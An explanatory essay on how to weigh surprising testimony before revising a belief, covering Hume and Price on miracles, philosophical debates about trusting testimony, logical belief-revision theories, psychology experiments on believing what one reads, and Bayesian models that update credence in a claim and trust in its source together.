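# How to evaluate surprising information before revising a belief

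## Reports, reliability and what counts as surprising

Most of what anyone knows about history, science, politics or distant places comes from other people. Philosophers use the word "testimony" for anything one person tells another, in court or out of it. Evaluating testimony before believing it means deciding whether to check it, how far to trust its source, and how much to change one's mind. This is hardest when the testimony contradicts something the hearer firmly believes.

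*Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) describes Anna, who sees on social media that a remote acquaintance has endorsed the false claim that vaccinating children causes autism. Anna believes it doesn't. Her credence in a claim is how probable she thinks it is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and her prior is the credence she held before she saw the post. Say her prior for the vaccine claim was 0.02. The post is a report, meaning a source's statement, true or false, that something is so. The source here is the acquaintance, but a newspaper, a thermometer or an anonymous account can also be one. Reliability is how closely a source's reports on a kind of question follow the truth. It depends on the topic, so the acquaintance may be reliable about local restaurants but not about immunology.

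Anna is certain of neither the claim nor the acquaintance's reliability, so she should revise her estimates of both. She should think the acquaintance less reliable, since she has good grounds to think the claim false. Her credence in the claim should go up a little, at least if she had thought the acquaintance highly reliable. Merdes and colleagues compare her position to an old psychology experiment. An experimenter picks one of two urns, one holding mostly blue chips and the other mostly red, and draws chips from it while a participant tries to work out which urn it is. The participant knows the proportions, but Anna does not, and she may also be mistaking red for blue. She therefore has to use each chip to judge both which urn she faces and how much a chip is worth as evidence.

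### Is it true, and why is this source saying it?

Before the acquaintance posted the claim that vaccines cause autism, its truth and the acquaintance's reliability were unrelated, because neither influences the other. (There are odd exceptions, such as the claim that people suffer from confirmation bias, which would make the people reporting it less reliable if it were true.) The post connects the two, because if the claim is false, something other than its truth led the acquaintance to post it, and Anna can ask what that was.

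The philosopher David Hume put this at the centre of his method in *Of Miracles* (1748). When a man said he had seen the dead restored to life, Hume asked whether it was more probable that the man should "deceive or be deceived" or that the event had happened. He was suspicious of witnesses who contradict each other, are few or of doubtful character, have an interest in what they affirm, hesitate, or insist too violently. His best example is gossip in a country town, where two young people of equal rank cannot meet twice without the neighbours saying they will marry. People enjoy telling such news, and being the first to tell it, so they would spread the rumour whether or not it was true. Hume therefore thought a sensible person would ignore it until better evidence came along. Anna can reason the same way. If her acquaintance shares anything alarming about children's health, the post would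 have appeared whether or not the claim was true.

A source of that sort is close to what modellers call a randomising source, one whose reports have no connection with the truth. A consistent liar is different because, as Merdes and colleagues point out, the liar's statements still depend systematically on the facts, so a listener who knew about the lying could reverse them. Consistent liars are probably rare, and a listener who assumes there are none avoids mistaking someone else for one.

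### Conflicting claims and merely specific ones

A low prior does not by itself make a claim suspect. When a newspaper prints the winning number in a lottery, readers are right to believe it, even though the odds against that particular number were millions to one. Those odds are far longer than the odds Anna gave the vaccine claim.

The two cases differ in where the rest of the credence lay. The lottery reader had spread it evenly over millions of other numbers, with no reason to favour any of them, and so can accept the printed number without giving up a belief. Anna had put nearly all of hers on a single alternative, which she would have to give up to accept the post. The possible errors also differ. A careless newspaper could print any of millions of wrong numbers, so it would rarely print this particular one by mistake, and the arithmetic of lottery reports depends on this. A yes-or-no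 question has only one wrong answer, so every mistaken report gives that answer.

Millican (2025) uses a similar pair of cases in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*. The first is a genetic test for a condition that one person in a million has. Unless the test is extraordinarily accurate, false positives will far outnumber true ones, so a positive result falls well short of establishing that someone has the condition. The second is a newspaper that reports a daily draw with four possible outcomes, the most common of which is vastly more likely than the rarest. The newspaper is equally accurate whichever outcome occurs. Its reports of the common outcome are almost certainly true, but a report of the rarest deserves much less belief, because the newspaper's occasional errors on the many ordinary days outnumber the days when the rarest outcome occurs. So a claim can be specific and still conflict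 with what one knows, if one of the alternatives was far more likely. The newspaper example also counts against Hume, who wrote as though a given kind of testimony had a fixed strength whatever it reported.

Some claims also surprise people because they describe something outside the hearer's experience. Hume's example is an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts of frost. Hume thought ice was unlike anything the prince knew but not contrary to his experience, since he had never been anywhere cold. Hume held that the prince "reasoned justly" in wanting very strong testimony, even though he was wrong about ice. Millican notes that this threatens to imply that nobody should ever accept a report of a surprising new phenomenon, which would put a stop to science. A newcomer to any subject is often in the prince's position, and their surprise may come more from gaps in their experience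 than from the claim itself.

### Should trust be the default?

Philosophers have argued since Hume about cases where the hearer doesn't know whether a source is reliable. Gelfert (2018) observes in *Testimony* that most on both sides agree that testimony gives people knowledge. They disagree about how and when it does so.

Hume thought people trust witnesses because they have found by experience that reports usually match the facts. Reductionists follow him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, they hold that a hearer is justified in believing a speaker only if the hearer has positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, reasons that do not themselves rest on testimony, and has no standing reason to think it false. Non-reductionists drop the demand for positive reasons and hold that a hearer may believe what people say unless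 there is reason to doubt it. They trace their view to Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, and their best-known modern defender is C. A. J. Coady, who gave the dispute its terminology.

The reductionists' best argument is that non-reductionism permits gullibility. Suppose a reader lands on an arbitrary website and finds a claim by an anonymous blogger, whom they have no particular reason to doubt and no reason to trust. If having no reason to doubt is enough, the reader may believe the claim, which seems irresponsible. In Jennifer Lackey's version, someone picks up a diary that aliens have dropped, written in what appears to be English, and has no idea whether it really is English or whether the aliens meant it seriously. Some non-reductionists accept that this person may believe the diary. Others, such as Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson, answer that a hearer must at least stay alert for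 signs of untrustworthiness. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, it is then not obvious that their position differs from reductionism in much more than name.

The strongest argument against reductionism is that hardly anyone has done the checking it requires. I might ask Bill whether Alice tells the truth, and Carly whether Bill does, but their answers are more testimony. Coady found several places where Hume, while describing the experience that supports trust in testimony, relied on other people's observations. A five-year-old who hears from her father that Australia occupies a whole continent has no record of his past accuracy to consult, yet few people would say she is wrong to believe him. Reid also argued that if trust came from experience, it would grow with experience, but it is strongest in small children, and experience later restrains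 it.

James Van Cleve has a good reply on the reductionists' behalf. Over his lifetime, he says, he has checked thousands of small reports, by finding the beer in the fridge or the restroom down the hall where someone said it would be. He argues that his trust in reports can rest on the share of those checks that came out right, however small a part of his beliefs they cover. The reply works for everyday matters but is weaker for immunology or ancient Greece, because people who are right about where the beer is may be wrong about those subjects. Local reductionists therefore ask for something narrower, reasons to think that this speaker is reliable on this topic and this occasion. But they have trouble explaining why a traveller who asks a stranger for directions in a foreign city, knowing nothing about the stranger, seems entitled to believe the answer.

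This disagreement mostly disappears when a claim conflicts with a firm belief. Non-reductionists no longer permit a hearer to simply believe a statement once she has a good reason to think it false, and what Anna already knows about vaccines is such a reason. On either view, she needs grounds for trusting the acquaintance on this subject that are strong enough to outweigh what she knows. The dispute still matters for street directions and lottery numbers, where the hearer has no evidence against the report. *Refining Reid's principle of credulity* describes how people may come to tell these cases apart: they start with a rule of accepting what others assert, and learn when to override it as they grow up. People may learn different exceptions, so two people can read the same post and respond differently.

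### The logic of accepting and refusing

Logicians came at the problem from another direction. They mostly left the source out and asked which old beliefs have to go when a new statement comes in. Their dominant theory is AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents a person's beliefs as a set K of sentences together with everything that follows from them. When a statement p arrives that contradicts K, the person removes the belief that p is false, loses as little else as possible, and then adds p:

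K \* p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Here \* stands for revision, ÷ for removal, + for addition and ¬p for "not p". One of the theory's basic postulates, called success, is that p always belongs to K \* p, which means the person ends up believing any new information they receive.

*From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) gives an example of this effect. Someone believes that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that the two are compatriots, and therefore infers that Massaguassú is in Portugal. This person is then told that Massaguassú is in Brazil. An AGM reasoner can choose which of the old beliefs to drop, perhaps the one about compatriots, but cannot doubt the new information.

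The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006, revised July 2026) ranks success, the requirement that new information be accepted, as the most controversial of the basic postulates for revision. If the new statement contradicts itself, accepting it commits a person to every sentence in the language, since in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. In *How to Expand your Beliefs in an Uncertain World*, Hartmann and Bovens consider the defence that success idealises by treating the newest information as if it came from a perfectly reliable source, as when God told Abraham that Sarah would bear a child. They reply that the idealisation fails when a later report conflicts with an earlier one. Today's report is treated as beyond doubt, but if tomorrow's contradicts it, tomorrow's must be accepted instead, which means today's source was not perfectly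 reliable.

Sven Ove Hansson and Makinson himself both objected to the success postulate in 1997. Hansson argued that new information may be less reliable than the old information it contradicts, and Makinson argued that some of it is "just too far-fetched or incredible" to accept. The alternative, called non-prioritised revision, takes several forms. *A Survey of non-Prioritized Belief Revision* (Hansson, 1999) defines it as revision in which new information gets no special priority for being new.

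| Method | What the person does with a report that p | Anna and the vaccine post |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-revision | Weighs p against the beliefs it contradicts and gives up the side with less epistemic value | She rejects the claim, because her existing beliefs are worth more |
| Screened revision | Protects a core of beliefs, and accepts p only if p is consistent with the core | She ignores the claim if vaccine safety is in her core |
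| Credibility-limited revision | Accepts p only if it belongs to a set of credible sentences | She leaves her beliefs as they were |
| Selective revision | Accepts only part of p, usually something weaker that follows from it | She accepts that vaccination can have some side effect |

In *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026), an agent who receives a destabilising statement ignores it to stay consistent. The agent therefore gives up success, the requirement that new information always be accepted.

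Refusing to accept a report can also be a mistake, as screened revision shows most clearly. If the Indian prince had put "water never turns solid" in his protected core, no number of travellers could have taught him about ice. A credence of exactly 0 has the same effect, because Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising credences, can never raise it. Logicians call a gentler option improvement, in which a report makes a statement more plausible without yet making it a belief, so that later reports need to add less plausibility before it is believed. Roughly the same should happen to Anna's 0.02.

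The methods in the table also leave out the reliability of the source, which has to be higher when the claim is less plausible. Hartmann and Bovens illustrate this with a story about a lecture on Greenland's wildlife, where a newcomer is replacing the expert. If the newcomer says that elk live in a certain valley, the listener believes it. If the newcomer says armadillos live there, the listener does not, even though nothing the listener knows strictly rules them out (sailors might have released a pair). The listener would believe the expert about wild boar but hesitates to believe the newcomer, and would not believe even the expert about armadillos.

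They then illustrate the trade-off with numbers. In their example, independent sources are each twenty times as likely to report something if it is true as if it is false, and a listener believes a set of statements when the credence that all of them are true is at least 0.80. Two reports bring that credence to 0.85. With a third report from an equally reliable source, the credence in all three statements is 0.99 if the new one is true exactly when the other two both are. If the new one has only a one-in-three chance of being true given the other two, the credence is 0.76, and the listener should not add it. If the sources were instead twenty-six times as likely to report a truth as a falsehood, the credence with that same statement included would be just over 0.80, and the listener should add it. Hartmann and Bovens admit that this approach requires more information than the logical methods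 do. Anna would have to find some estimate of how reliable her acquaintance is.

That suggests an order of work. A person first holds off believing for long enough to decide whether the claim is worth checking. If it is, it helps to know roughly how far one report from such a source could move a reasonable person, since that determines how much checking is needed. The person then considers which signs of credibility mean anything, who is behind the claim, and how often they have been right on this kind of question. Next, they look for other sources, perhaps with a search engine or AI assistant, and check whether those sources found the information themselves or copied it. Scammers try to prevent these checks by demanding action at once, so their messages need separate handling. The person settles on a new credence last, when it is as easy to doubt too much as too little.

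## Pausing before belief, and deciding whether to check

Anna can hold off believing the vaccine post only if people can understand a claim without believing it. In the seventeenth century, René Descartes thought that the mind first understands an idea and then accepts or rejects it. Baruch Spinoza thought that understanding an idea already involves accepting it, and that rejecting it takes a further step. If Spinoza was right, nobody can pause before believing, and Anna can at most drop the belief quickly.

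### Experiments in favour of Spinoza

The two views predict the same outcome when people have time to finish thinking, so a test has to interrupt them. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) explained why in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* by comparing the mind to a library. One librarian puts red tags on fiction and blue tags on nonfiction, so an untagged book is clearly one that nobody has read yet. Another saves work by tagging only the fiction, so a new novel looks like nonfiction until the librarian gets to it. Interrupting the first librarian leaves both kinds of book untagged and recognizably unread, while interrupting the second leaves some novels looking like nonfiction but no nonfiction looking like fiction.

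Gilbert and colleagues gave 35 students statements such as "a twyrin is a doctor", supposedly translated from Hopi. The words were invented, so the students could not rely on what they already knew. After most statements, the word "true" or "false" appeared on the screen. Sometimes a tone sounded a moment later, and the students had to press a button as fast as they could. In a second experiment, students watched videos of smiling men and learned whether each man was really happy, again with occasional interruptions.

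The third experiment had no interruptions. Students learned about an imaginary animal, the glark, until they knew, for instance, that glarks have white fur. They then read some sentences quickly without judging them, and judged the same sentences about ten seconds later.

| Experiment | Condition | True items judged correctly | False items judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented Hopi words | Not interrupted | 55% | 55% |
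| Invented Hopi words | Interrupted | 58% | 35% |
| Smiling men | Not interrupted | 60% | 65% |
| Smiling men | Interrupted | 65% | 35% |
| Glarks | Judged at first sight | 91.6% | 83.1% |
| Glarks | Read quickly first | 95.9% | 75.5% |

Interruption impaired people's memory of what was false but not of what was true, as Spinoza's view predicts. The glark students knew the right answers, yet they were more likely to call it true that glarks have brown fur if they had just read it. For about half of the false smiles, students learned that the smile was false before they saw it, but this did not help them. Gilbert and colleagues took this as a sign that people cannot adopt a sceptical frame of mind in advance. But they had usable data from only eighteen people, too few to rule out a modest benefit from a warning.

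Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone then tested whether the effect reached people's decisions, in *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993). Participants played the part of trial judges and read two crime reports, with true statements in black and false ones in red. The false statements made one crime look worse and the other look milder. Half of the participants also had to watch for a particular digit among numbers moving across the screen. Undistracted readers recommended 7.03 years in prison when the false statements made the crime look worse and 6.03 when they made it look milder, according to *Do We Believe Everything We’re Told?*, an essay on these experiments. The distracted readers recommended 11.15 years and 5.83. In a further experiment, in which participants judged a college student, hurrying them had a similar effect to distracting them. (Fraudsters also hurry people.)

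### Guesses, plausibility and vigilance

The Hopi statements give people little reason to remember that they are false, because learning that a monishna is not a star tells a person almost nothing. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) used descriptions of people instead. They found Gilbert's pattern for descriptions that were uninformative if false, such as "this person walks barefoot to work", but not for those that were informative if false, such as "this person is liberal". The Psychonomic Society's *How do we decide what’s true or false?* explains that people who learn that "Amy is liberal" is false remember that Amy is conservative. People also quickly reject a statement such as "soft soap is edible", even when distracted, because they know enough about soap.

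*The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions* (Vorms, Harris and Hahn, 2019), the study most relevant to surprising claims, repeated the Hopi experiment with plausible and implausible statements about the real world. When the statements were plausible, people mistook false ones for true more often than true ones for false, and the reverse happened with implausible statements. Anna is therefore less likely to absorb a false claim that strikes her as absurd than one that sounds about right, but she is more likely to forget that an absurd-sounding claim turned out to be true.

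A more basic objection is that the participants may have been guessing. Someone who has to answer but has forgotten whether a statement was true may say "true" because most of what people hear is true. Street and Richardson (2015), in *Descartes Versus Spinoza*, found that people leaned towards "true" when forced into a quick choice between true and false, but not when they could say they were undecided. Street and Kingstone (2016), in *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes*, added distraction. Their participants watched silent eight-second clips of people talking, and learned after each clip whether the speaker had lied. Those who later had to choose between "truth" and "lie" called 56% of speakers truthful when they had been distracted and 47% when they had not. Among participants who could also answer "unsure", the figures were 51% and 48% with the "unsure" answers excluded, a difference small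 enough to be chance. Street and Kingstone also note that police officers tend to judge suspects' statements to be lies, which makes sense if people guess from what they expect in a given setting.

Some invented numbers show how guessing could produce Gilbert's results. Let *d* be the chance that a person remembers the verdict on a statement, and *g* the chance of guessing "true" when they do not. The chance of a right answer is then

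d + (1 − d) × g for a true statement, and d + (1 − d) × (1 − g) for a false one.

If *d* is 0.3 and *g* is 0.5, people get 65% of the true statements and 65% of the false ones right. If distraction then lowers *d* to 0.1 for both kinds of statement and raises *g* to 0.65, people get about 69% of the true statements right and 42% of the false ones. This resembles the result with the smiling men, even though distraction damaged memory for truth and falsehood equally.

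Gilbert and colleagues had foreseen the objection. If their students had been unsure about the interrupted statements, they should have answered more slowly, but they did not. The students also wrongly called 8% of statements they had never seen "false" and only 3% "true", so they did not seem to favour "true" when they did not know. But a person may guess differently about a statement that looks familiar, and later researchers who estimated memory and guessing separately got different results. The Psychonomic Society's article describes one such study, by Lena Nadarevic and Edgar Erdfelder, in which interrupted participants did guess "true" more often. After adjusting for this guessing, the study found that interruption had damaged memory for true Hopi statements but not for false ones, which neither philosopher's view predicts. In a larger experiment, reported in *Remembering the truth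 or falsity of advertising claims*, Nadarevic and Bell (2024) showed 208 people claims about fictitious products, most with a badge marking the claim as true or false. People remembered the two verdicts about equally well, whether they saw mostly true or mostly false claims.

Guessing does not explain every result. Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018), in *The Power of the Truth Bias*, had 74 students listen to crime reports in which one speaker read the true statements and another read the false ones. The students knew which speaker to disregard. They still judged the criminal more harshly when the false statements made the crime look worse, and the undistracted students did so as much as the distracted ones (by 0.57 and 0.48 standard deviations). A version on a screen, closer to the 1993 original, gave larger effects, again in both groups. Pantazi and colleagues think that false statements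 affect judgment more in a coherent story than in a list, where a reader can deal with them one at a time. This fits a point in *Belief*, a recent philosophical defence of Spinoza's view, that people go on to reason from the information they take in while distracted. Such reasoning is harder to explain as a guess on a memory test.

Another reason to doubt that people believe whatever they understand is that liars could then exploit them so easily that listening would hardly be worth the risk. Sperber, Clément and colleagues, in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that people have mental mechanisms that guard against this. They compare it to walking through a crowd, where pedestrians trust strangers not to bump into them but keep track of where the strangers are going and pay closer attention when someone swerves. On this account, understanding a speaker means recognising what the speaker wants one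 to believe, which leaves open whether to believe it. The philosopher Kourken Michaelian questioned the theory's basic claims, and Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, replied that speakers are honest largely because their hearers are on guard. If that is right, a source with nothing to lose from being caught out, such as an anonymous account, deserves less trust than a colleague.

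People can pause before believing a claim, most easily when it clashes with something they know, when knowing it was false would tell them something, and when they are allowed to remain undecided. Gilbert's work now supports only a narrower warning, that distracted people lose track of which statements were false. Pantazi and colleagues add that this can happen even when people pay full attention.

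### Why correcting a belief later is costly

If Anna believes the post now and later learns that it is false, it could keep influencing her reasoning. In a 1994 study, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave people a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later correction said the closet had been empty. When asked what could have caused the thick smoke, many readers still blamed the paint, including readers who remembered the correction.

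Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) report in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* that later reviews and meta-analyses agree that even detailed corrections rarely remove it completely. A correction works better when it comes with another explanation. The paint had explained the smoke, so a reader who stops believing in the paint no longer has an explanation. Johnson and Seifert's readers mentioned the paint less often if they also learned of evidence of arson. Someone who finds out that a claim they believed is false should therefore also try to find out what happened instead.

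The effect also occurs outside laboratories. Lewandowsky (2012) discusses the makers of Listerine mouthwash, who had to advertise that it did not prevent colds after decades of suggesting that it did. The corrective campaign had a fairly large budget but only a limited effect.

People also need to pay attention to a correction for it to work. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* reports an experiment in which people who read a correction of a claim that was new to them later believed the claim less than people who had seen neither the claim nor the correction. Among people who read the correction while busy with another task, it neither lowered nor raised belief in the claim. The lack of any increase counts against the worry that a correction can backfire by making a false claim familiar.

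A person who plans to believe now and revise later is relying on a correction that may never reach them, may reach them while they are busy, and will probably not remove the belief completely. By then they may also have passed the claim on. Waiting does much less harm, unless the claim calls for quick action.

### Ignoring, holding or checking

Anna can ignore the post, hold its claim in mind as unverified, or check it. Most claims people come across online deserve to be ignored, because people's actions don't depend on them. Kozyreva, Wineburg, Lewandowsky and Hertwig (2023) call the skill of choosing what to ignore "critical ignoring". They argue that the close reading and hard thinking that schools teach are a poor response to material designed to capture attention, since a person who carefully analyses every dubious post has already given its author the attention they wanted. They suggest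 removing temptations, for example by switching off notifications, and not responding to people who post to provoke. They also recommend lateral reading, which means leaving a page to see what others say about its source before reading the page itself.

The glark experiment gives another reason to ignore a claim early. A few seconds of quick reading made false sentences seem truer, even to people who knew better, and repeated exposure can have a similar effect. But a person who ignores everything that contradicts their beliefs will never find out that they were wrong. The Indian prince could reasonably have ignored stories about ice because he had no plans to travel north, but not just because they were strange.

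It is hard to keep treating a claim as unverified, because people forget that they never verified it. Nadarevic and Bell used badges to mark some product claims as true or false, and left others without a badge, telling participants that nobody had checked those. When most claims were true, participants who recognised a claim had a 62% chance of remembering its status if it was marked true, 66% if it was marked false, and only 26% if it was unchecked. When most claims were false, the figures were 61%, 57% and 36%. Part of the gap may come from the missing badge, since a blank space is easy to forget. Writing down who made the claim, and that nobody has confirmed it, would avoid relying on memory or on a blank space.

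Considering a claim can also bias the search for evidence. Gilbert and colleagues cite research in which merely entertaining an idea made evidence that might confirm it seem more informative. The best remedy they knew of was to consider the opposite. Before Anna looks anything up, she could ask what she would expect to find if vaccines did not cause autism, and look for that too.

### When a check is worth its cost

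Whether to check a report depends on what the person might do in response. Suppose a man with an old diesel car reads in a neighbourhood group that his city will ban such cars next year. He thinks there is a 20% chance that the report is true. If he sells the car in a hurry and the report is false, he loses $1,000. If he keeps it and the report is true, he loses $200, because he will have to sell later at a lower price. Otherwise he loses nothing.

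Selling now has an expected cost of 0.8 × 1,000 = 800 dollars, and keeping the car has an expected cost of 0.2 × 200 = 40 dollars. He should keep it. To find the credence at which he should change his mind, call the credence *p* and set the two costs equal:

(1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 200, so p = 1,000 / 1,200 ≈ 0.83

He should sell only if his credence is above 0.83. In general, the threshold is the loss from acting on a false claim divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from failing to act on a true one. If the two losses in the example were swapped, the threshold would fall to 0.17, and he should sell at a credence of 0.2 even though he thinks the report is probably false. For the same reason, someone with a nut allergy can sensibly put down a biscuit after hearing an unreliable rumour that it contains nuts, even if they don't believe the rumour.

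Suppose he can make a check that is certain to give the right answer. If he doesn't check, he will keep the car and expect to lose 40 dollars. If he does, he will sell the car if the report is true, keep it if the report is false, and lose nothing either way. The check is therefore worth up to 40 dollars to him, in money or time. Ten minutes on the city's website is worth spending, but a lawyer's opinion would cost more than 40 dollars.

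The value of the check changes with his credence. At 0.02, which was Anna's prior for the vaccine claim, it would be worth 4 dollars. It rises to about 167 dollars at the threshold of 0.83, where he has most trouble deciding whether to sell, and falls to 50 dollars at 0.95. He does not need a precise credence to use these figures. If he can only place it between 0.1 and 0.4, he should still keep the car, and a decisive check is worth between 20 and 80 dollars. He should also count what other people stand to lose, so a check is worth more if he is about to forward the report to neighbours who own similar cars.

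Most checks are not decisive, and some are worth nothing. Suppose the man asks a friend who correctly identifies 90% of true reports and 90% of false ones. Out of 100 reports like this one, 20 would be true and 80 false. The friend would confirm 18 of the true ones and 8 of the false ones, so a confirmed report has an 18 in 26 chance of being true, or 0.69. That is much higher than 0.2 but still below the 0.83 at which he should sell. He would keep the car whatever the friend said, so for this decision he has no reason to ask. If the friend were right 98% of the time, confirmation would raise his credence to 0.92 and he should sell. Asking would then be worth about 23 dollars, allowing for the friend's occasional mistakes.

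## How much one report should change your mind

The car owner's friend, who was right about 90% of reports, raised his credence in the ban from 0.2 to 0.69. Counting reports gave that answer, but Bayes' rule gives it faster:

P(claim | evidence) = P(evidence | claim) × P(claim) / P(evidence)

P stands for probability and the upright bar for "given", so P(evidence | claim) is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true. The same rule gives the credence that the claim is false:

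P(not claim | evidence) = P(evidence | not claim) × P(not claim) / P(evidence)

Dividing the equation for the claim by the equation for its denial removes P(evidence), which is often hard to estimate, and leaves the odds form of the rule:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds are the credence that a claim is true divided by the credence that it is false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The car owner's prior odds were 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. His friend confirms 90% of true reports and 10% of false ones, so his confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 9. Multiplying the prior odds by 9 gives new odds of 9 to 4, which is a credence of 9 / (9 + 4), or about 0.69.

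If a source would be just as likely to make a report if the claim were false, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the report should not change the hearer's credence. Hume's gossiping neighbours come close to this. A report with a ratio of 19 is much stronger evidence, but the resulting credence also depends on the prior. Such a report raises a credence of 0.5 to 0.95, but a credence of 0.01 only to 0.16.

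The rule is named after Thomas Bayes, whose essay on probability appeared in 1763, after his death. The philosopher John Earman notes in *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles* (1993) that the formula appears neither in the essay nor in the work of Richard Price, who arranged the essay's publication. But Price cited the essay when he attacked Hume's argument about miracles, and their disagreement is still a good introduction to the subject.

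### Revising belief and trust together

Anna does not know how reliable her acquaintance is, so she has no likelihood ratio to multiply by. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, who also devised the story about armadillos in Greenland, proposed a simple way to construct one. As Merdes and colleagues explain, it assumes that a reliable source always affirms the claim if it is true and denies it if it is false. It also assumes that an unreliable source answers at random, with a fixed chance of affirming the claim whether or not it is true. Real people do not answer at random. The model treats unreliable people as if they did because a hearer often has no idea what would lead them to say one thing rather than another.

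Let *h* be the hearer's prior credence in the claim, *r* the chance that the source is reliable, and *a* the chance that a randomising source would say this anyway. If the claim is true, the report can come from a reliable source or from a randomising source that happens to affirm it. If the claim is false, only a randomising source would affirm it. So

P(report | true) = r + (1 − r)a

P(report | false) = (1 − r)a

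The overall chance of hearing the report weights these by the prior:

h[r + (1 − r)a] + (1 − h)(1 − r)a = hr + (1 − r)a

The new credence is the share of this total in which the claim is true:

new credence = h[r + (1 − r)a] / [hr + (1 − r)a]

The hearer's trust, meaning the credence that the source is reliable, changes too. A reliable source makes the report only when the claim is true, and the chance of both together is *hr*, because reliability and truth are unrelated before the report arrives. Therefore

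new trust = hr / [hr + (1 − r)a]

Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.01, its source has a 0.9 chance of being reliable, and an unreliable source, which answers at random, would affirm the claim half the time. If the source affirms the claim, the claim's probability rises to 0.0095 / 0.059, or about 0.16, and the probability that the source is reliable falls to 0.009 / 0.059, or about 0.15.

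Whole numbers make it easier to see why trust in the source falls so far. On 2,000 occasions like this one, the claim would be true 20 times. The source would be reliable on 18 of those and affirm the claim each time. On the other 2 it would answer at random and affirm the claim once. The claim would be false 1,980 times. The source would answer at random on 198 of those and affirm the claim 99 times. That makes 118 affirmations, of which 19 are true and 18 come from the source when it is reliable. Although the source is right 95% of the time overall, because even its random answers are right half the time, most of its reports of claims this improbable are false.

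Dividing P(report | true) by P(report | false) gives a likelihood ratio of 1 + r / [(1 − r)a]. The ratio depends heavily on *a*, as the table shows for a claim with a prior of 0.01 and a source with a 0.9 chance of being reliable.

| Chance that a randomising source would say this | Likelihood ratio | New credence | New trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 19 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
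| 0.1 | 91 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 901 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 9,001 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Trust stays at 0.9 in the row where *a* equals the prior, *h*. Whenever the two are equal, hr + (1 − r)a simplifies to *h*, so the new trust is hr / h, or *r*. A hearer should therefore lose trust in a source when the probability that an unreliable source would make the claim is higher than the claim's prior probability, and gain trust when it is lower.

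Anna's prior for the vaccine claim was 0.02. If she had given her acquaintance a 0.9 chance of being reliable about medicine, with *a* at 0.5, the post should raise her credence to 0.28 and lower her trust in the acquaintance to 0.26. If she had given the acquaintance a 0.5 chance of being reliable, her credence should rise to 0.06 and her trust should fall to 0.04. If she also knows that the acquaintance passes on nearly every alarming story about children, so that *a* is 0.9, her credence should rise only to 0.04.

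These figures are rough, partly because the assumptions are so simple. One assumption is that a reliable source would certainly report the claim if it were true. If a reliable source would report it only one time in ten, and a randomising source still reported it as often as before, the likelihood ratio in the worked example would drop from 19 to 2.8.

Another assumption is that an unreliable source can be useless but not misleading. In a rival model by the philosopher Erik Olsson, the hearer considers every degree of reliability, from always right to always wrong, and takes the average, M, as the chance that a report is correct. If the prior credence is h, the new credence is Mh / [Mh + (1 − M)(1 − h)]. An M of 0.95 raises a credence of 0.01 to 0.16, just as before, but an M of 0.4 lowers it to 0.007. Merdes and colleagues find it troubling that a report supporting a claim can count as evidence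 against it because of the hearer's prior opinion of the source. But people may reason this way. Landes and Osimani (2020), in *On the Assessed Strength of Agents' Bias*, cite experiments in which people's view of unreliable sources was closer to Olsson's than to Bovens and Hartmann's.

### Hume's maxim and Price's reply

Hume concluded that testimony cannot establish a miracle, such as a dead man restored to life, unless "its falsehood would be more miraculous" than the event. The same rule ought to work for merely unlikely events. A hearer would compare how often that kind of testimony is false with how often such events happen, and believe the testimony only if false testimony is rarer.

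Price objected that this would make people reject much of what they rightly believe. In a 1767 dissertation, reprinted in Earman's *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), Price pointed out that most ordinary events are extremely improbable until somebody reports them. He imagined a newspaper that is right about two in three of the unusual events it reports, such as a death by lightning or the birth of triplets. A reader who rejected nine such stories because each event was rarer than a newspaper error would be rejecting six true ones.

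Price claimed that improbability "as such" does not make testimony less capable of reporting the truth. Witnesses go wrong because they mean to deceive or because they are mistaken. Price thought that if an honest witness makes a mistake one time in ten, the witness's report makes the odds nine to one that an event happened, however unlikely it was beforehand.

One of Price's own examples refutes this. Someone draws a ball in the dark from a heap of 99 white balls and one black ball, and a witness who errs one time in ten reports that it is black. In 1,000 such draws, the ball would on average be black 10 times, and the witness would call it black on 9 of them. It would be white 990 times, and the witness would mistakenly call it black on 99 of those. Only 9 of the 108 reports of a black ball would be true, or one in twelve, whereas Price put the odds at nine to one in favor of black. Earman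 works through a similar case with one white ball among 1,000 and finds that a report of white has only a 1 in 112 chance of being true.

The newspaper example has a different problem. If two-thirds of the unusual stories in the paper are true, that figure already accounts for how rare the events are, and it is what the reader wanted to know. Millican observes that Price switched from the chance that a witness will report an event correctly to the chance that a given report is correct. In the black ball example, the first chance is 0.9 and the second is about 0.08.

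### One ticket in a million

Price was right about lotteries, though. Suppose a paper with a 0.9 chance of being reliable names the winner of a draw with a million tickets. The prior for that ticket is 0.000001. If the paper is unreliable and prints a number at random, the chance that it would print this one is also 0.000001. The new credence is

0.000001 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.000001) / (0.000001 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.9

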